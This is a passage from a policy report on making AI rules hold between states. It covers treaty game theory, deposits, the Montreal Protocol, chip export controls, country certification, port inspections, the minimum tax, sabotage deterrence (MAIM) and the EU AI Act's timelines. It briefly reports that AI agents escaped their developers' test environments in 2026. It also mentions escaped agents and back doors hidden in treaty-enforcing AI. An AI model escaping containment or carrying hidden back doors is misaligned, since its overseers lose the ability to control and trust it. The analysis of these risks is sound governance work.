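| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 16.5 |
| 10.5 | 11 | 0.5 | 11 | 9.5 |
| 18.5 | 19 | 0.5 | 19 | 1.5 |

Nearly all states join the treaty only when cooperation would gain them little. In another version of Barrett's model, members choose how much to do, and each further step costs more than the last. A stable treaty then has at most three members, however many states there are.

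Political scientists call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they otherwise would. A deep treaty tends to attract few members because states gain more by staying out, while members may be no more able to punish them for it. If the harshest penalty members will impose on an outsider is 5, they can hold every state to a rule with a net burden of 4, but not to one with a net burden of 20. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties largely because most treaties require little of them. Barrett later showed that a shallow treaty that every state joins can sometimes do more good than a deep one that few join.

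A rule against competitive displacement can't be very shallow, because it has to remove most of the advantage states would gain by breaking it.

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it. Suppose the treaty needs all 20 states, and each state's compliance costs it 3.5 but gives every member a benefit of 1. Each state knows that its refusal would cancel the treaty, so joining is worth 16.5 and refusing is worth nothing. But if one state refused, the other 19 could still gain 15.5 each by going ahead without it. A state that expects them to do so will stay out or demand a lot in return for joining. The clause is more credible when the others really would abandon the treaty. That would probably be true of a treaty that needed both the United States and China, since neither is likely to hold back its own developers while the other's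 move ahead.

Trade measures can make a large treaty stable. Suppose that members and non-members stop trading certain goods, and that each lost trading relationship costs both sides 0.4. Complying still costs a state 3.5 and brings it a benefit of 1, so joining has a net cost of 2.5. If 13 others are members, a state that joins keeps trade worth 5.2 with them and loses trade worth 2.4 with the remaining six. The difference of 2.8 exceeds the net cost, so it joins. With only 12 other members, the difference is 2.0 and it stays out. States therefore want to be members only when at least 13 others are, so negotiators can combine trade measures with a membership threshold, having the treaty start only when it has 14 members.

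Members also have to be willing to lose the trade. Barrett argues that trade restrictions are more credible when they benefit the members too, for example by stopping factories from moving to countries outside the treaty.

### Deposits and jointly built enforcers

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows how hard it is to punish a sovereign state. A country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. The country had to carry out this penalty itself, and it could avoid it by leaving. Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty.

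In *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* (2012), Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that each state pay a deposit when it ratifies a climate agreement, and perhaps more each year. A state gets the full amount back if it meets its target and loses some or all of it if it falls short. In the paper's two-state example, a deposit of 4 has the same effect as a penalty of 4, but nobody has to collect the money from an unwilling government. The other members also don't have to hurt themselves to punish a cheat, as they do when they cut off trade.

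States still have to agree to pay in. In 2009, Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt suggested refunding everyone immediately if even one state refuses. This refund rule works like a minimum-participation clause and has the same weakness.

For AI, the deposit might have to be enormous. Suppose that a state values a decisive lead at $5 trillion, and inspectors have a 76 per cent chance of catching it before it gains that lead. Cheating would then succeed 24 per cent of the time and be worth $1.2 trillion on average. The state would lose its deposit the other 76 per cent of the time, so to deter cheating the deposit would have to exceed about $1.6 trillion, roughly half of China's foreign exchange reserves. Smaller deposits could still deter lesser breaches, such as failing to declare a data centre or report an incident. The states would also need to trust whoever held the money. After Western governments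 froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, China would be unlikely to accept a bank in New York or Brussels as the holder.

Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), suggest that states could jointly build AI systems to enforce their treaties. Engineers from both sides would design the system and inspect each other's work. The states could then give it limited powers, such as cutting the electricity to a data centre that broke the rule. Because neither government could stop the system alone, each could trust the other's promise to hold even if the balance of power later changed.

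Nobody can yet build an AI safe enough to put in charge of a treaty between nuclear powers, so it would be reckless to try. Inspectors can't read a trained model's future behaviour from its weights, and one side might hide a back door in it. In 2026, AI agents got out of the environments their own developers had built to test them. A simpler device might be enough for now. Two states could fit a declared data centre with a lock that shuts off the power unless both renew their permission every month. The lock needs no AI, but each state would have to accept that the other could shut down a data centre out of spite.

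### How the Montreal Protocol became universal

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the strongest example of a near-universal rule without a world government. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the protocol two years later.

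The Montreal Protocol's targets were fairly modest at first. Richer countries had to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and poorer ones got an extra ten years. The Protocol took effect in 1989, once at least 11 states accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members then tightened the targets, agreeing in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely and in 1992 to bring the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

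The trade limits gave states a reason to join the Protocol. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. A non-party could avoid these limits by showing that it met the same targets. South Korea, which exported products containing CFCs, joined in 1992, apparently in large part because the limits threatened its markets. The limits also discouraged chemical companies from moving production to countries outside the Protocol.

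Poorer states had a different objection. China and India used few CFCs per person, but hundreds of millions of their households would soon want refrigerators, and both governments refused to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the treaty's members created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donor and recipient countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

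Modestly priced substitutes also helped. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had opposed controls for years, but it was well placed to sell the replacements, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so members agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

The United States also had less to fear from free riders than the two-state example suggests, because it would have gained from the cuts even if no other country had made them. A 1988 study by its Environmental Protection Agency put the American cost of the cuts at $21 billion. The study estimated the benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at about $3.6 trillion under the Protocol and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone.

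### The unexpected CFC-11

Universal membership did not stop all cheating. By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, a chemical that makes foam expand. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the air was falling much more slowly than it should have been. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012, and that at least part of the increase came from eastern Asia.

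The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam companies in China soon afterwards. Eighteen admitted using CFC-11, and some said this was common in the industry because CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives. This is competitive displacement on a small scale, since factories that obeyed the rule had higher costs than those that broke it.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. They could not locate the source of the rest, partly because few monitoring stations are close enough to other industrial regions. China denied that the problem was as large as the measurements suggested, but it raided factories, prosecuted offenders and improved its testing. By 2019 global emissions were back to about 52,000 tonnes, roughly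 their level before the increase.

So the system worked, but it took about six years, and the other members never penalised China. The ozone layer could tolerate the delay.

### How AI differs from CFCs

| Condition | CFCs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes, a small number of chemical companies | Yes for advanced chips, no for software |
| Substitutes | Available at modest cost | None for a model that gives its owner a lead |
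| Gain from acting alone | Large, at least for the United States | Small if rivals keep racing |
| Agreement about the harm | Broad by the late 1980s | Disputed |
| Military value | Almost none | High |
| Evidence of a breach | In the air, where anyone can measure it | Inside guarded buildings |
| Time to correct a breach | Years | Possibly weeks |

AI has the same kind of concentrated supply chain that made the trade limits effective. Richer states could also offer poorer ones computing power or access to good models in return for joining, but China weakens that offer by giving its models away.

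The lack of substitutes is a bigger problem. A refrigerator works nearly as well without CFCs, but a general who wants the best available system for planning a war won't accept a safer one that is a year behind. Researchers could reduce the problem by finding precautions that hardly slow development, which would do more than any treaty clause to make AI resemble the ozone case.

American chip controls resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade limits but lack their most useful feature, which was that a country could escape them by joining the protocol or meeting its targets. Nobody has offered China the best chips in exchange for accepting an AI safety rule, so the controls may slow China down but give it no reason to accept one.

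The offer will also lose value over time. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the treasury secretary saying China has ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it may buy, because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China is "probably many years behind". If so, the United States still has something valuable to trade, though Chinese officials may expect to need it less each year.

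### Where the talks stood in December 2026

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding limit on how it develops AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development, which he said would eventually require China's cooperation. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips. According to the Associated Press, China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called his proposal a Cold War playbook.

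These statements reject Amodei's terms. The claim that China has rejected any slowdown comes from David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, who opposes a slowdown himself. Beijing might refuse a slowdown on any terms, but a proposal that also asks it to accept a permanent disadvantage can't show whether it would. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the same week that the need for cooperation was growing.

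Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. They set up a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Each government can benefit from such a channel even if it distrusts the other, because a warning could keep it from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack. This makes the channel much easier to maintain than a limit on AI development.

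The two governments have not published a definition of an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the channel with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident was. In an interview with VOA, the American state broadcaster, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an agent breaking into computers in the other country could trigger a warning. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. A government can't pass on a warning until it receives one, and OpenAI took almost a month to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion after recording it internally.

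On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the dialogue to cover how each side tests advanced models before release and keeps them under human control. He also said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. Exchanging test methods could help states agree on the facts, but it gives neither country a reason to hold back a model that fails the tests.

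Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its chip controls, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. Bessent said after the meeting that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

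China's foreign ministry published a vaguer account, which said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. If the new understanding exists in the form Bessent described, it goes further than the two countries' 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained what counts as a major operation, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would check.

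Trump then announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details or timetable. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, calls this a significant change, since Trump had argued that regulation would help China win. At the summit that week, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also had to decide the future of a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Since they would be discussing both AI and trade, one side could offer trade concessions in return for inspections, which would be closer to the Montreal bargain than anything they have announced.

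### The Call for Control

Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full. Its 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. They called for:

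- mandatory testing of models before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks;
- common standards between governments, shared reports of serious incidents, and help for countries that lack expertise;
- a possible international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The statement is not binding and sets no thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at its launch. India, Japan and South Korea were also missing. A treaty among the original signatories alone would bind very few of the competing developers, so the signatories' restraint offers other states little.

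France led a separate statement on 9 November, the Paris call on AI safety and security. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the leaders of six countries among the call's signatories, along with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. They promised a shared approach to evaluating advanced models and an early-warning system. The companies' involvement helps because they have information that governments lack. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

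The governments behind the September statement have more leverage than they have used. The European Union can refuse access to a market that most large developers want. The Dutch prime minister also signed, and the lithography company ASML is based in the Netherlands. If these governments offered market access and ASML's machines to every state that accepted inspections and to no others, joining would bring a real advantage. The Netherlands would take a large risk by doing this alone, because it depends on the United States for its defence and ASML's machines contain American parts.

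## Limiting what states outside the rule can do

A rule can last without every country joining if the countries outside it cannot get enough chips, money or customers to displace those inside. Slowing the growth of the countries outside may do more to preserve the rule than persuading one more of them to join. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Instrument | What the outsider loses | What it costs the members | How the outsider may respond |
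|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Chips, and the machines that make them | Lost sales, and the work of policing other countries | Buy through others, rent abroad, build its own |
| Trade bars | Customers in member states | Fewer or dearer products, trade disputes | Join, sell elsewhere, disguise where a product came from |
| Top-up charges | The profit from having laxer rules | Paperwork, and a risk of retaliation | Tighten its own rules, or demand an exemption |
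| Threats of sabotage | The project itself | A risk of war | Hide or fortify the project, make the same threat |

### Chip export controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the best test so far of whether denying a rival an input can hold back its AI development, although they don't enforce a safety rule.

Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries, or to a company headquartered in China wherever it took delivery (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). But Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI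 chips*, 2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres already providing more than that have 90 days to get a licence. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and it covers linked data centres as well as single ones. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 chips would take 39 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years for one of 10²⁶.

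Suppose the rule cut off all of China's remote access, and China's computing power otherwise doubled every year. Losing a quarter of that computing power would set China back by five months, and losing a third by seven. Even a 90 per cent cut would set it back by only 3.3 years. A single cut in a rival's chips delays it by a fixed amount of time, so controls must also slow the doubling to have a lasting effect.

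The rule also burdens countries it does not target. Exporters now need licences to export to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government thinks are more likely than most to let chips through to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates and predicts immediate disruption for some chip designers in friendly countries, notably Israel. Washington has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister had already announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

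### Leaks, and how far behind China is

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, put the 2024 number between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. At $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost $4.2 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls on everything from chips to machine tools, had a budget of about $191 million that year.

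One suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that the company diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Singh reports that critics have asked why the Commerce Department never put it on its trade blacklist. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China. If he is right, some of those companies may have rented the chips abroad.

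Chinese developers remain slightly behind American ones. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. This doesn't prove that the controls work, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. A chip shortage may also limit how many customers a Chinese developer can serve more than it limits how good its best model is.

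The seven-month American lead suggests how much time American developers could spend on precautions before Chinese ones caught up. A rule that delayed American models by three months once would leave them ahead, but one that set them back three months every year would erase the lead in a little over two years if nothing slowed China.

### Whether controls buy time or speed up substitution

Supporters of the controls say they gain time. Critics reply that they give China a reason to build its own chips, after which the United States will have nothing left to withhold. Both can be right, depending on how fast domestic production grows. Suppose a country could import 100,000 chips this year and 20 per cent more each year after that. Controls cut this year's supply to 30,000, but its own factories then increase that supply by 50 per cent a year. After about five and a half years, its annual supply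 overtakes what it would have imported, although its total stock of chips takes a few years longer to catch up. If supply grows by only 25 per cent a year, annual supply takes nearly thirty years to catch up.

The United States has recently tried selling China more chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it the H200, which is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials seem to have hoped this would slow China's push for chip independence without giving up the American lead. Chinese companies had been developing their own chips more intensively since 2022, and Huawei's were becoming good enough for many uses.

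The rule that followed in January, which Federal Register (2026) gives in full, ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence for these chips. They now decide each application separately, under conditions that include the following:

- the exporter may send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it ships to American customers;
- the sales may not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need;
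- an independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample of each shipment;
- the buyer has to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) adds that a presidential proclamation put a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States. None of the conditions requires a Chinese buyer to test its AI models for danger. The United States thus gave up part of its leverage in return for money and some control over who uses the chips.

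Bessent's remarks in November suggest that few sales followed. Chinese regulators had considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought Chinese chips. This weakens the case for relaxing the controls, since China kept pursuing independence when it could have bought more American chips. China also wanted its own chip industry well before 2022. But a company that relies on Nvidia can lose its supply whenever Washington changes policy, so four years of controls may have made China wary of American chips even when they are for sale.

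How fast China can replace the chips depends largely on whether it can get the machines that make them. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and building a rival to ASML is much harder than designing a chip. If states inside an AI rule wanted to keep an input from states outside it for a decade, the machines would be a better choice than the chips.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

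Members can also refuse to buy from states outside the rule. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify a country if its AI laws met a common standard and its regulators could enforce them. National regulators would license the companies, the largest models and the data centres. Companies would deal only with their own country's regulators, which should reduce the risk of foreign inspectors stealing their secrets.

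Members would refuse to import products that used AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export chips and models to that country. In the stronger version of the proposal, a country has to apply these bars to keep its own certificate. Normally each state would rather leave punishing an outsider to the others. Under this version, a state that went on trading with the outsider would become an outsider itself, so members would have to organise to avoid enforcement. Trager and colleagues warn that this could also work in reverse, because one large market's departure might start a cascade of others.

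Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards and audits each country's regulator, but it cannot ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it finds that their regulator falls short of those standards. When it downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and recovered its rating in September 2023.

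AI is harder to keep out of a country than an aircraft, which has to land, because AI can arrive over a cable or leave no trace in a product it helped to make. Customs officers can't tell, for example, whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export control frameworks will have to change to deal with it. Members could more easily start with chips and with AI services that customers use directly than with everything AI has helped to produce.

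A trade bar can still reduce the money an outsider has for its next model. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop and each 1 per cent of the world market brings in $500 million of profit before that cost. A developer confined to a home market with 15 per cent of the world's customers earns $7.5 billion, so it loses $2.5 billion on every model. A small country might be unable to cover that loss, but a large one could easily cover it if it thought the model would bring military or economic power. The proposal also leaves out military AI, which a loss of customers is unlikely to stop.

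### Flags of convenience and port inspections

Shipping shows how certification can fail when certifiers compete for business. A ship follows the safety law of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can usually choose the flag. Some countries attract foreign owners by charging low fees and checking little, so sailors call their flags "flags of convenience". This is regulatory arbitrage, because the owner puts the ship under another country's law without moving the business.

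It is now normal to register a ship outside its owner's country. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have 45 per cent of the world fleet's carrying capacity on their registers, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The largest fleets belong to owners in Greece, China and Japan.

In 1982, four years after the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its cargo on the coast of Brittany, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports. The agreement, called the Paris MoU, now has 27 active members, including Canada. Inspectors can hold an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it and can ban repeat offenders. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 16,474 inspections, 688 detentions and 19 bans for 2025.

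| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 29% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% |

The three largest open registers do much better than their reputation suggests, and all three are on the Paris MoU's white list of well-performing flags. One likely reason is that inspectors visit a ship more often if its flag has a bad record. Owners lose money while a ship sits in port, so a register that keeps its ships in good order is more attractive to them. The port states gave Liberia a reason to raise its standards without having any authority over it. The detention rates overstate how bad the world's ships are, because inspectors look for the risky ones.

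*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, which covers the equivalent agreement in the Asia-Pacific region, presents the correlation between detentions and a falling accident rate as proof that inspections work. The correlation is encouraging, but ships might have become safer without the inspections.

The system covers only ships that enter members' ports. The Paris MoU says some possibly substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping, and it complains of false flags and fraudulent certificates. *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* links the growth of this "shadow fleet" to sanctions and tighter regulation. Standards may also be slipping among ships that stop, since the Paris MoU detention rate rose from 2.94 per cent of inspections in 2020 to 4.18 per cent in 2025. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report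 2025* gives a detention rate of 6.78 per cent for the Black Sea, the highest there since 2007.

For AI, the closest thing to a port is a service that a foreign developer cannot do without, such as a member country's data centres, app stores or banks. Members cannot use this leverage on a developer that needs none of these services, just as port inspectors cannot check a tanker that never docks. Port inspectors check the ship as well as its papers. Members should likewise test foreign models rather than rely on the home country's certificate, because a country that wants to attract AI companies is tempted to certify carelessly, as some ship registers were.

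### Letting other states collect the difference

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a global minimum tax, under which multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax in every country where they operate. A country doesn't have to raise its own rate, but if it taxes a group's profits at less than 15 per cent, other countries may collect the difference.

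Suppose that a French group makes a profit of €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. The group pays €5 million there and is €10 million short of the minimum. Leaving aside a deduction for staff and equipment, countries can claim the €10 million in this order:

1. The low-tax country may collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, France may collect it from the parent company.
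3. If France doesn't either, other countries where the group operates may divide the €10 million according to how many of the group's staff and physical assets each of them has.

The group pays €15 million whichever country collects it, so the low-tax country has a strong reason to collect the €10 million itself rather than leave it to others. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 per cent for large multinationals in 2025. The minimum tax makes an outsider's low rate nearly useless to the companies it was meant to attract, even if the outsider signs nothing.

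The United States then obtained an exemption. In 2025 Congress was considering extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the third step to American companies. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, agreed in June to exempt American companies, and Congress dropped the proposed taxes. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the official reason for the exemption was that American law already taxes these companies' profits robustly enough. According to RSM (2026), 147 countries and territories agreed to the arrangement in January 2026, and the United States was the only country that qualified.

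EY (2026) explains that American groups are now exempt from the second and third steps but not the first. An American group in the example would still pay €15 million if the low-tax country had adopted a domestic top-up tax. Without that tax, no other country could collect the missing €10 million under the minimum tax. The United States might collect some of it under its own law, but that law applies a lower minimum rate and averages a company's foreign profits across countries, so high taxes in one can offset low taxes in another. The group would then pay between €5 million and about €13 million, while its French competitor would pay €15 million.

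So a large state can exempt its companies from much of such a rule if it can threaten other states with something worse. It could not exempt them from the taxes that host countries charge on profits made there. The exemption gives low-tax countries a reason to repeal their domestic top-up taxes to attract American groups. But a country that did so would leave other governments to collect the top-up on the profits that non-American groups make there.

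Members could use the same method against lax AI rules. If a developer saved €10 million a year because its government didn't require safety tests, the countries where it sold its products could charge it €10 million between them, each in proportion to its sales there. They would cancel the charge if the developer's own government required the tests or collected the money itself. Like any tax, the charge wouldn't deter a developer that expected a decisive lead to be worth more. It would also be hardest to apply to developers in the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI and are best able to demand an exemption.

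### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states stop a rival from using AI to dominate the world, even one that ignores every treaty, by threatening to sabotage its project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They claim it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, since each could expect to be ruined by a competitor's project whether the competitor controlled the resulting system or lost control of it.

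The threatened state could escalate in steps. It would begin by spying, then secretly degrade the training of the rival's model, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres or their power supply. Missile strikes would come later, and broader hostilities last. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat is credible because data centres are much easier to damage than to protect. Burying one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and hackers or disloyal staff could still compromise it.

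"Superintelligence Strategy" compares the vulnerability of AI data centres to sabotage with the vulnerability that kept the peace between nuclear powers, and argues that states should preserve it. States would agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They would build the data centres far from cities and make clear in advance what would provoke each kind of attack. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections, which could identify data centres that only serve ordinary customers and spare them from sabotage.

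MAIM is in one respect much harder to operate than nuclear deterrence, which punishes an attack that everybody can see. A state using MAIM has to act before the harm occurs, based on a guess about what an AI system will be able to do. Suppose the state is watching 50 large foreign projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. Its intelligence services recognise such a bid 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless projects. They can expect about five false alarms, and any given alarm has only a 16 per cent chance of being correct. Inspections would improve those odds, but they would also show a potential attacker where to strike.

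The other serious danger is escalation. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* considers deterrence promising but warns that states might protect their projects so well against hacking and other sabotage that rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a situation it calls dangerously unstable. It also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay AI. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, destroyed perhaps a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

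A threat to strike the project is less believable if the strike would only delay it. Suppose that a leader considers nuclear war and domination by a rival equally bad, and that a strike has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war. If the strike would end the project for good, it makes sense once the leader thinks the project has more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to domination. If the strike would only halve that chance, the leader would have to think the chance was above 20 per cent without a strike. The rival may doubt that the leader is that worried and continue the project.

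Sabotage is also useless against most competitive displacement. A state might risk a war to stop a rival from building a machine that could disarm it, but it will not bomb a data centre to stop AI from doing accountants' work.

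## Why regulators fall behind, and how a rule can be built to keep up

Chip limits, penalties and inspection methods depend on facts about the technology, such as how much compute a dangerous model needs. Those facts can change while officials are drafting the rule.

Regulators fall behind for two reasons. First, they are slow, because legislatures take years to act, testing bodies lack staff, and companies know far more about their models than governments do. Second, a government that could act in time may decide not to, because it fears that strict rules will hand the lead to a rival. Hiring more inspectors helps only with the first problem.

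### How long the AI Act took

The AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models when the European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and negotiators added such rules when the law was already halfway through the legislative process. The Act's provisions then took effect in phases, which the law firm CMS sets out along with the changes made in 2026.

| Date | What happened, or is due to happen | Full months since the proposal |
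|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the Act | 37 |
| February 2025 | Bans on the worst practices begin | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems begin | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside other products begin | 87 |

AI can improve a lot in 63 months. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a study that timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software. For each AI model, it then estimated the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length was about nine seconds for GPT-3, released in 2020, and about an hour for the best model of early 2025. It had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps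 faster since 2024. At one doubling every seven months, it would double nine times in 63 months, a 512-fold increase.

There is good reason to be very cautious about that number. The tasks were tidier than most real work, and few of them were long, so the test becomes less reliable as models improve. A 50% success rate is too low for many jobs, and when METR required 80%, the tasks models could complete were only about a fifth as long. A model that can do a task 500 times as long is also not 500 times as dangerous. But even if the true doubling time were 14 months, task length would grow about 23-fold over 63 months, which is still a large change for a law not to account for.

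### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants and scoring people for credit. Developers of AI systems for these uses were supposed to meet many duties from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and moved the deadline to December 2027. The deadline for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys became August 2028.

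Freshfields, another law firm, explains that the harmonised standards weren't going to be ready in time. These are technical specifications that a company can follow to show that it meets the law. CMS adds that official guidance was late and that member states were slow to set up their national authorities. If the duties had not been delayed, companies would have had no agreed way to prove they were meeting them, and some countries might have had no authority to check.

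So slowness explains much of the postponement, though pressure also contributed. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments were also meant to reduce the burden of regulation. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that machinery containing AI was spared double regulation after the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied for it.

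The Commission had proposed the wider package on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so the amendment took eight months, compared with 39 for the original Act. The comparison is a little unfair because postponing a duty is easier than creating one, but it suggests that European legislators can move quickly when a deadline is close and inaction would cause problems.

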